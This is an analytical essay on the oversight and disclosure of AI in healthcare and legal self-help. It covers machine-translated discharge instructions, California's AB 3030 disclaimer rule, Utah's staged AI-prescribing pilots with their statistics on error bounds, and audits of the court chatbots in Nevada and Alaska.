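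The evidence for teach-back in this setting is mostly indirect. Ki and colleagues mention that doctors use it across language barriers, but none of the experiments above tested it. Mehandru and colleagues note that patients can overestimate how well they understand a complicated discharge plan, so asking "do you understand?" is a poor substitute. In the London study of cancer consent, researchers discovered the volunteers' misunderstandings by questioning them afterwards. This is a good reason to ask patients what they have understood, but it doesn't show how many harmful translation errors teach-back would catch.

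Khoong and colleagues similarly recommend having patients read the translation while a clinician gives the instructions aloud. Khoong also told Carroll, who reported on the study, that a translator should walk patients through the text. A bilingual person doing this could notice where the sheet differs from what the doctor says. This takes interpreter time, but much less than a new written translation. But it doesn't help a family that receives the sheet by post several days later.

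### A second opinion

Patients often turn to relatives, who may be no more reliable than software. In *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions ‘Not Ready for Prime Time’* (2021), the emergency doctor Breena Taira recalls hearing a clinician tell a patient about a liver problem, which a family member translated into Spanish as a kidney problem. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the clinician would not have noticed the error without someone like Taira walking past.

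Another translation program is easier to find at home. Carpuat and colleagues describe research in which people compared the output of several tools to understand a text better, with some positive effects. A patient can do this only if she has the English original, which is a good reason to include it with the translation, as Khoong and colleagues advise. If the two translations differ on the kidney medicine, she knows what to ask about. Matching translations are less informative, because both programs may have mistranslated "hold".

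Software could also compare the two texts directly, without a back-translation that might hide the error. Oksanen trained a second copy of the farm-manual model to do this and describe any difference it found. Again leaving aside removed conditions, it detected 90% of the planted errors, up from 22% before training, although it caught only 62% of the errors in units. Its reports were in English, but a similar system could write them in the patient's language, so both sides could use this approach. The main weakness was false alarms. When Oksanen checked a sample of the alerts on genuine Finnish translations, most were wrong. A patient who gets a false warning about a correct dose might stop taking her medicine, so a hospital that offered the tool would also need to give her a number to call and have an interpreter available when she called.

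## California's notice rule and what patients can consent to

A patient can ask for a second opinion on a message only if something makes her doubt it. Since 1 January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required healthcare providers to tell patients when generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) wrote a message about their health. The law does not require anyone to ask for patients' permission. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), Calderon, the legislator who introduced the law, argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and that this confusion could put them off seeking care.

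### Which messages need a disclaimer

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. It covers written and spoken messages that contain "patient clinical information", which means information about a patient's health and excludes administrative matters such as appointments and bills. The law does not cover insurers, so an insurer that uses AI to write a letter refusing to pay for a scan does not have to notify the patient under this law. Software companies have no direct duty either, although they may need to help their customers comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

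Each message must carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The position depends on the type of message:

| Type of message | Where the disclaimer goes |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and similar messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chats | Prominently throughout |
| Phone calls and other audio | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

The message must also explain clearly how to reach a human, who can be a health professional, another employee or some "other appropriate person". The law sets no deadline for a reply.

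Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

### A test result with and without review

Suppose a clinic's software drafts this message and posts it straight to a patient's online account: "Your kidney function is slightly lower than last year. This is common at your age. Please repeat the test in three months." Because the message is about her health and nobody has read it, it must begin with a disclaimer that software wrote it, and it must tell her how to contact someone. The clinic does not have to tell her that nobody checked the message or how often such messages are wrong.

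If her doctor reads the draft, compares it with the laboratory report and sends it unchanged, the patient receives the same words with no disclaimer. Omitting the disclaimer is reasonable if the review is careful, because the doctor may know something a disclaimer would not reveal, such as that the patient takes a medicine that can damage the kidneys. But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record. A doctor who clears forty drafts between appointments may honestly believe that she has reviewed them all. The exemption therefore encourages clinics to have someone read each message, but also to count a glance as a review.

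The Medical Board's 2024 analysis describes an earlier draft of the bill, in which the disclaimer on a reviewed message would have told patients both that AI wrote the message and that a human reviewed it. That would have been more informative, but it would also have labeled a great many routine messages, and patients might have stopped noticing the disclaimer.

From 1 January 2027, a disclaimer may no longer be enough for a message that no clinician has read. The governor signed another bill, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) covers the July version of the bill, which bars providers from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. That version still allowed automated messages that involve no professional judgment, such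 as telling patients that their records have been updated. A message saying "Your result is ready" would therefore be acceptable, but "This is common at your age" interprets the result, and a regulator could decide that only a licensed person may do that.

AB 3030 appears unchanged. Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* lists only the 2024 enactment, and the Medical Board described the notice requirement as current law in August 2026. How actively the state enforces it is less clear. Licensing authorities handle violations by hospitals and clinics, and two medical boards handle violations by doctors. The Medical Board's 2026 analysis mentions that the board's website has information about the rule. It mentions no disciplinary cases, but it is a short document about a different bill. Patients are unlikely to report many violations because they usually can't tell when a message is missing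 its label.

### Is a translation "generated"?

AB 3030 doesn't mention translation. If a doctor writes a discharge sheet in English and a language model translates it into Vietnamese, it is debatable whether AI generated the sheet.

One view is that the doctor generated the Vietnamese text, since she decided all of its content. A legal commentary on LexBlog gives language models that "generate original text" as the familiar example of generative AI, and a translation is not original in that sense. The other view is that the AI generated it, since the doctor chose none of the Vietnamese words. This view relies on the law's definition of generative AI, which covers any AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", including text. A Vietnamese text produced from an English one is derived almost by definition.

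European guidance gives some support to the first view. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their output so that other software can recognise it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require marking for AI summaries but exempt AI translations and spelling corrections. But the exemption for translations comes from an exception for output that does not substantially change the meaning of the input, and AB 3030 has no such exception. A patient who reads only Vietnamese also can't tell whether the meaning has changed, so the reason for the European exemption is weak in her case.

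The second view therefore seems stronger, at least for language models, but it leads to an odd result. The exemption for reviewed messages requires a licensed or certified health professional, and a translator is not normally one. The federal rule under Section 1557 requires a qualified translator, and a nurse or doctor is not normally one of those. If the translation counts as generated and the sheet is important enough for the federal rule to apply, the two laws combine like this:

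| Who checked the Vietnamese sheet | Satisfies the federal rule? | Needs a California disclaimer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Yes |
| A doctor who read only the English | No | Probably |
| A qualified translator without a health licence | Yes | Yes |
| A licensed nurse who reads Vietnamese but is not a qualified translator | No | No |
| A licensed nurse who is also a qualified translator | Yes | No |

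The doctor's case is uncertain because she has reviewed what she wrote but not what the patient will read. Treating that as a review would defeat the purpose of the exemption. A careful hospital would add the disclaimer even after having a translator check the sheet, perhaps with a line mentioning the check.

### What informed consent would require

AB 3030 falls well short of informed consent, which requires disclosure, understanding, a voluntary decision and a real alternative. It provides only part of the disclosure, since the patient learns where the message came from but nothing about the risk. The same disclaimer could appear on a Spanish sheet and a Somali one, although the software in the Seattle test was far less reliable in Somali. A Somali-speaking parent would need to know at least that to make a sensible decision.

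Nobody has to check that the patient understands the disclaimer, although the London cancer study showed that many people misunderstand even a much fuller explanation.

The patient also cannot decide whether the provider uses AI, because the disclaimer arrives with the finished message. By then the software has processed her information, and she can decide only whether to rely on the result. A provider that wanted consent would have to ask earlier, for example when she registers.

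The contact instructions come closest to offering an alternative to the AI message. They help if the person who picks up the phone can answer the patient's question, but the law doesn't require the provider to replace the AI message with one written by a human. A number that leads to a recorded menu in English doesn't help a patient who speaks only Vietnamese. Another new California law will require large businesses to give customers access to human agents from January 2027, but it has exceptions for certain hospital communications, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

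### When software translates the notice or the consent form

Suppose a hospital asks patients for permission to use machine translation, and its English form reads, "You may refuse machine translation. A human translation is free and takes three days." If the hospital uses software to translate the form into Vietnamese, a patient who can't read the English has to trust the software when deciding whether to trust it. The Vietnamese version might wrongly say that a human translation costs extra. The patient signs because she can't afford one, and the hospital files an English form that appears to show valid consent.

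National Voices found that language barriers in England sometimes led to patients being treated without their consent. A signature on a badly translated form can hide the lack of consent.

The disclaimer is the same every time, so a professional can translate it in advance at little cost. AB 3030 doesn't specify a language, but it requires a disclaimer that "indicates to the patient" that AI was involved. An English disclaimer above a Vietnamese message doesn't do that for a patient who can't read English.

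A hospital can have its consent form translated once, but answering patients' questions about it takes an interpreter. An interpreter could often go through the discharge sheet with the patient in the time it takes to explain the risks of machine translation. Without one, the hospital can't obtain proper consent, so individual consent to machine translation is hardest to obtain where patients most need the software.

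### How patients react to disclosure

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how patients respond when they learn that AI wrote a message. In late 2023, they invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina to take part, and 1,455 responded.

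Participants read imaginary exchanges in which a patient asked about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Each question had one reply written by doctors and one by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Doctors had checked the AI replies and made minimal changes. A reply could come with a statement that a human had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement. The researchers assigned these at random, so some statements were false. There were 18 combinations of question, author and statement, and each participant received three, one per question.

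Participants preferred the AI replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On 5-point scales, AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for participants felt. But a statement that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a statement that a human had written it, and by 0.09 points compared with no statement:

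| What participants were told | Share satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| A human wrote the reply | 82% |
| Nothing | 81% |
| AI wrote the reply | 78% |

Cavalier and colleagues did not find that the statement's effect depended on who had really written the reply or how serious the question was. Participants were about as satisfied with no statement as when they thought a human was the author, which may mean that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that sends AI messages without a label benefits from a false assumption.

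The drop in satisfaction is small, so it is a poor reason not to tell patients about the AI, as Cavalier and colleagues conclude. But the participants were imagining someone else's problem. They were also older than the committee members who did not respond and more likely to have a degree, and only 67 were Hispanic. Patients might react differently now that AI messages are more familiar, or if they have had a bad experience with them.

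In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five possible disclosures. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, described the message as "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Cavalier and colleagues attribute its popularity to brevity, and Duke is adopting it. But it is also reassuring because it names the doctor as the author. The wording may be fair for a draft the doctor has checked, though California would not require a disclaimer in that case. On a message the doctor has not read, it would be misleading and probably would not satisfy AB 3030.

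The experiment measured how patients feel about disclosure. It could not show whether disclosure helps them avoid harm, because doctors had already checked every AI reply and no errors had been planted for participants to find. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for testing that. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, an earlier study, also found that people were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies. But they were most satisfied with the AI's answers about the heart, while clinicians rated its answers about hormone disorders highest for information quality and empathy.

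### What patients gain from being asked

The usual argument for disclosure is respect for autonomy. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including its source, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. They cite several writers who regard disclosure as a duty whether or not patients like the result. On this view, a patient should be told about an AI translation even if she can't check it, because she may object to AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as privacy, and only she can decide how much those reasons matter to her.

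Disclosure can also discourage careless use of AI, even if patients ignore the notice. A clinic that would be embarrassed to put "generated by AI" above a cancer result can avoid the label by having a doctor read the message. This may be AB 3030's most useful effect, though it depends on the doctor actually reviewing the message.

The opposing argument is that patients can do little with the information. Cavalier and colleagues quote the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice means much to patients but also thinks a full account of the technology and its risks could overwhelm them. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-written messages, of which 20 contain a serious error, and the disclaimer prompts 5% of patients to call. If patients can't tell good messages from bad ones, the clinic will receive about 50 calls and find about one of the 20 errors. A nurse who checked 50 messages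 at random would find about as many. Patients will sometimes do better than random checks because they know things the software may not, such as which medicines they actually take, but they will do about the same when the error is a fluent mistranslation of a dose.

Asking for consent achieves even less when the patient has no alternative, as with the Romanian-speaking man with chest pain. His agreement to the translation app would not be evidence that the app was good enough. A hospital may also treat a signature as permission to use poor software and blame the patient for accepting it. Disclaimers on a public chatbot, like the one New York City ran for business owners, can shift responsibility to its users in the same way.

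Notice is still worth giving, because it takes little effort and some patients will use it. Consent is worth seeking when the hospital can tell the patient something specific about the risk and the patient can choose a human service without a dangerous delay. In other cases the hospital should have to show that the software is good enough, whatever the patient has signed. Cavalier and colleagues also suggest letting each patient choose in advance whether to receive information about AI, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to administer.

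### The European duty to inform

The European Union has a broader duty to inform people about AI, but most of it has not taken effect. Article 26(11) of the AI Act, as quoted by activeMind.legal, applies to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess asylum applications and claims for public benefits. If such a system makes or helps make decisions about people, its deployer must tell them that they are subject to it. Like AB 3030, the article requires notice but not permission. It has no general exemption like AB 3030's for output that a professional has reviewed, so a person should receive notice even when an official makes the final decision.

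The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were not ready. Some people may wait longer, because systems in use before that date generally fall outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

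Since 2 August 2026, a separate duty has required that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would cover a hospital chatbot but not a translated letter, because the patient who receives the letter is not interacting with the translation software.

The postponed duty may not help with translations either. The Act's recital 53, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, treats the translation of initial documents as preparatory work with very little effect on the later decision. This could keep translation software out of the high-risk category. An asylum seeker whose "I" was translated as "we" might never receive notice, even after December 2027, although the translation could decide the case.

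## Utah's staged permission for AI prescribing

Utah is testing what happens when a state lets AI do clinical work without a licensed person, a practice California is about to restrict. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah use an app to send photographs of their face and details of their health. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

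The AI can only choose treatments from a preapproved list, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The list consists of low-risk medicines that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The AI may not prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected.

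A patient can see whether her spots clear up, but she can't easily tell whether another treatment would have worked better or whether the app mistook a different skin problem for acne. A physician can check both, whereas a doctor can't check a translation into a language she doesn't read. Utah therefore has to decide how long physicians should keep checking every prescription.

### How the state suspends its own rules

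Utah normally requires a licence to prescribe, but Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows exceptions. The state's AI office, part of the Department of Commerce, can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use AI in ways a state rule would otherwise prevent. In return, the company accepts limits on use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting duties. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time. The act covers any regulated field and lets the courts sign agreements, so it could in principle apply to legal services.

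Nolla's contract with the state, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing* (2026), relaxes the rules only for the service Nolla proposed. Under the contract, the state does not endorse or approve the technology, and Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising. Nolla may still make factual statements, however, and many patients will probably hear "authorised by the state of Utah" as an endorsement.

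Doctronic, a New York startup, runs a Utah pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. An earlier contract, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out which rules the state stops enforcing. The office, Doctronic and the Division signed it in October 2025. The Division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice, provided Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also promises not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against physicians who lend their names to the renewals without dealing with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

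A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves questions unanswered, including whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA declined to comment on the renewal pilot, saying it was outside its remit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

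### The stages

For Nolla's first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample. Doctronic's stages follow the same pattern with larger numbers:

| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
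| Physician approves each decision in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews decisions afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | At least 10% | 5 to 10% |

Nolla's AI handles one condition and a few skin medicines, whereas Doctronic's covers about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. This may explain why Nolla's pilot has shorter stages, even though it issues new prescriptions and starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one.

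Patients who want to know how closely physicians supervise the Nolla pilot will find two different accounts. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription at first, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The state's FAQ describes two independent physicians at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples. It also requires good results "across hundreds of cases" before reviews become retrospective, which is difficult to achieve with 100 patients. The protocol attached to the agreement binds Nolla.

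### Who judges, and by what threshold

Companies can propose their own safety benchmarks, but the AI office and the Division must approve them, after outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comment. The office also gets a demonstration version of the product to test and attack, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The AI is then released in stages and must meet a threshold to advance. To leave the stage in which every prescription is reviewed in advance, an AI like Nolla's must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. Doctronic's original agreement listed the rates that Doctronic would measure, including how often its AI agreed with physicians, but did not say how high they had to be.

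Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety because it gives a dispute over the strength of a gel the same weight as a cancer mistaken for a spot. Average scores in Seattle could hide a few dangerous sections in a similar way. The state partly corrects for this equal weighting in the renewal pilot by having Doctronic rate the medical risk of each disagreement. Physicians also disagree with each other, so their own rate of agreement is a fairer comparison than perfection. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Board, the state reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves.

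Nolla's AI could also pass a 95% agreement threshold by luck, because 100 cases is a small sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If they agreed in exactly 96 of the first 100 pilot cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 99%, so the true agreement rate could be below the threshold.

The reviewers may also have an interest in the result. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. He may still be strict, but his role at Nolla makes outside audits important. The AI office says independent firms and academic health organisations will examine the AI's decisions with patients' identities removed.

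### What 100 cases without a serious error would prove

Suppose the AI makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

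This is the 95% upper bound. For Nolla's first 100 patients it is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. But one serious error in the first 100 cases would raise the bound to about 4.7%, and the 500-patient figure holds only if reviewers find no serious errors in the second stage either.

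A pilot of this size can easily miss rare harms. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 5,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 500 will be affected. Lowering the upper bound on the injury rate to one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 cases without such an injury. This uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but it is much less so for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could lead to a stroke or a fatal bleed.

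The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the AI makes no serious errors with them, the upper bound on the serious error rate for that group is 26%. Utah addressed a similar problem in the renewal pilot. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so the AI might have moved to the next stage for antidepressants on the basis of renewals for blood pressure tablets. The revised terms require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

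Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. This could improve the AI, but strictly speaking the count should start again after any change that could affect its decisions. Nolla's fixed list of treatments limits how badly an update could go wrong, though a new version could still choose the wrong treatment from it.

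The calculation counts only the errors reviewers notice. If a physician overlooks half of the serious errors, a clean record in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. A second physician who also missed half, independently of the first, would reduce that to about 4%. In practice, the two physicians would probably miss many of the same errors, because they would see the same photographs and AI recommendation. Neither could spot a pregnancy the patient had not mentioned. Language could cause errors too. The state has heard that patients value Doctronic's multilingual support, but a reviewer who doesn't read the patient's language may have to rely on a machine translation of her answers.

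Sampling in the third stage makes errors even easier to miss. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions and five are seriously wrong, a rate that 500 cases without a serious error would not have ruled out. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

### Reports, stopping and liability

Nolla must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports covering agreement with physicians, hard stops, referrals to physicians and complaints. It must also report any severe injury, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. Such a report suspends the AI's power to prescribe alone, and physicians must again review every prescription. This is a strong safeguard against harms that somebody notices and attributes to the treatment, such as a bad skin reaction.

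The AI office can end any agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic's contract lets the company withdraw just as freely. The office must also carry out regular audits. A patient can leave the service or complain but cannot stop it for others. The Medical Board only advises, so it cannot stop the service either.

If the AI harms a patient, she can sue the company or the physician named on the prescription. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and Nolla had to show them to the state before launch. Nolla must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Self-insurance is the weaker option, because a startup that runs out of money cannot pay for an injury discovered later. The statute exempts the state from liability, and Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the two state offices that arise from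 its pilot.

These rules give patients clearer protection than patients have in an English hospital where a nurse uses a free translation app, but that protection still depends on the patient realising that the prescription was wrong.

### What patients are told and can refuse

Before Doctronic's AI discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to contact the company or complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing. According to the company's protocol, patients also consent to take part and can ask for a physician at any point. Nolla's patients can request a free video or telephone consultation with a physician at any hour.

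This comes closer to informed consent than California's disclaimer does, because the patient learns about the AI before it acts and has a human alternative. But the disclosures required of Doctronic don't include how often physicians disagree with the AI, or whether a physician will check the decision before the pharmacy receives it. That omission becomes more serious once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, because the prescription carries a physician's name and a patient may reasonably assume that the physician has read it.

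Nolla may not sell patients' data, but it may show patients advertisements for specific products if it labels the ads and discloses any commercial ties. This creates a potential conflict of interest, because the service also decides what medicine patients need.

### The case for staging and the objections to it

Supporters of the pilots mainly argue that people need easier access to care. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that patients who can't renew a prescription in time may stop taking their medicine. The argument is weaker for mild acne, which is rarely urgent, but an answer within minutes for a few dollars still helps someone who would otherwise wait months or go without treatment.

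The other argument is that real use provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, while physicians limit the damage. The renewal pilot offers some support. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and none of the disagreements between the AI and physicians rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list. But the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic's protocol has no comparison group, so even good results may not show whether patients did better than they would have at an ordinary clinic.

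In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. They worried that the AI would authorise prescriptions without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. The heads of the Division and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

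That was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not answer the objection. The first stage is meant to determine whether the AI can later act without prior approval, which is what worried the board. The state's stronger reply is that the AI must perform well enough at each stage before moving to the next. About four months after launch, Doctronic's AI was still in the first stage. The board's working group now meets regularly with the office, so the letter seems to have given physicians more influence, though not a veto.

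The American Medical Association objects that AI lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide on renewals independently, and would rather see it support physicians. For example, a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, but Doctronic's AI can't (Drug Topics, 2026). Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions about side effects and other medicines may improve on current practice. But those questions won't reveal that a patient's blood pressure has risen without symptoms. Doctronic's patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, so the risk depends on how long the state allows between visits.

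Staged release also needs a regulator with enough time and expertise to read the reports, run the audits and refuse to move a system to the next stage when the evidence is weak. The legislature told the AI office to foster innovation as well as protect the public. In its slides for the Medical Board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

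## Legal help chatbots for people without a lawyer

People who ask a chatbot about an eviction or a custody dispute usually have nobody to check the answer, unlike patients in Utah's pilots, which begin with a physician checking every prescription. About two thirds of litigants in US civil courts represent themselves, as Steenhuis and Harvey note in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (2026). More than 90% of low-income Americans may be unable to get enough legal help with civil disputes, according to WFDD's *Legal Aid of North Carolina launches AI tool* (2024).

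Many of these people already seem to be using AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study, published in November 2026, of civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties. More than a third of the lawsuits that weren't about debt collection showed signs of AI writing. Such figures depend on detection software, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors too often flag writing by non-native English speakers. Court records provide evidence that doesn't depend on detectors. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers accounted for 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the federal courts in the 2025 financial year, up from a long-term average of 11%. The growth was in types of case that rely on formulaic documents,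 which chatbots write easily, though this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

### Why users miss the mistake

Suppose a tenant's landlord sues to evict her, and she asks a chatbot how long she has to respond. It answers ten days, but her court allows five. She understands the answer and has no reason to doubt it. Tenants who miss this deadline often lose by default, as the Stanford Legal Design Lab explains, and law enforcement officers then remove them and their belongings from the home.

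A missing defence is even harder to notice than a wrong date. If the landlord ignored a broken heater all winter, the tenant may have a defence, but she has to raise it. A lawyer would ask about repairs, but if the chatbot doesn't, its answer will still look complete to anyone who doesn't know the law. If she loses, she may think the law was against her. A wrong form does less damage if a court clerk rejects it quickly, but she may have lost several of her five days by then.

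### Nevada's courts have their chatbot audited

Nevada's court administrators developed a chatbot with the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada and launched it in June 2024, according to Nevada Lawyer (2025). It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes invented answers less likely but still possible. The Nevada Judiciary advertises multilingual support, so some users have to trust software for both the law and the translation.

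Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, examined the chatbot on the courts' behalf that spring. Keith Porcaro is a law professor at Duke University, and the audit was a class project. The class rated answers from 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). The scale ran from "harmful", for incorrect or misleading answers that might hurt someone who followed them, to "helpful and actionable", for correct answers that gave the user a next step. About 46% of answers earned the top grade and 1% earned the bottom one. That 1% is roughly 15 answers if each session counts once.

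The auditors recommended that the chatbot recognise high-risk situations better and give more specific directions, such as to call 911 or child protective services. Duke Law mentions no changes by Nevada in response. Legal Aid of North Carolina had earlier asked Porcaro's class to audit the first six months of LIA, its own chatbot, and allowed Duke to publish the findings. The charity's board chair credits that audit with helping to turn a basic product into a robust one. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) launched a rebuilt version that November, advertising faster, more dependable performance and better data protection. A second audit would show whether the answers also improved.

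The Nevada audit's great strength is its use of real questions. Porcaro points out that people bring these tools "messy stories" that are often emotional and incomplete, which invented test questions tend not to be. But the auditors could see only what users typed. If a mother asked about custody forms without mentioning that her husband had threatened her, a correct answer about forms might earn a high grade. The auditors also could not tell from the transcripts whether anyone filed the right form in time.

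A 1% rate of harmful answers would mean 100 in 10,000 sessions. Porcaro says that nobody has yet found the right balance between the people a chatbot helps and the few it harms, and that audits should give courts enough detail to decide. In Nevada, then, the courts decide whether the chatbot is good enough. Duke Law does not describe any threshold the chatbot had to meet or any role for litigants in setting one.

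### Alaska asks for perfection

Alaska's court officials started with a strict threshold for their chatbot. "We need to be 100% accurate," Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, says in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Marz usually prefers to release a basic version of new software and improve it later, but feared that a wrong or incomplete answer from this chatbot could seriously harm a family or an estate.

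The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Marz wanted it to work like the court's family law helpline, where employees give free guidance. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the court's legal team turned its documents into pairs of questions and answers for AVA to draw on. AVA still inferred incorrect legal principles in early tests. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Alaskans would be much less likely to notice an invented rule about an estate's debts than that mistake.

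The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and the developer, LawDroid, corrected AVA. Reviewing 91 answers by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, though *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) puts the number at 15. The team kept some questions that AVA had answered wrongly, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

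A test this short cannot show that a chatbot is close to 100% accurate. By the calculation applied to Utah's pilots above, 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. A perfect score on all 91 questions would lower that limit to about 3%, and a perfect score on about 300 would be needed to get it below 1%. The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people ask. The team deliberately included hard ones, which makes a perfect score more impressive, although LawDroid had already adjusted AVA in response to earlier answers, which weakens the result. The short list is more useful for checking whether an update has broken something, which the court will have to do regularly because AVA runs on commercial models that their developers change and retire.

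Testing changed the project in other ways. Work planned for three months took more than 15. People who tried early versions disliked AVA's condolences because they had already heard enough from everyone else, so the team removed them. Users were well placed to judge the condolences, but not whether AVA was right about probate law. Marz also gave up the goal of having AVA match the court's human staff, because its answers were still sometimes inaccurate or incomplete.

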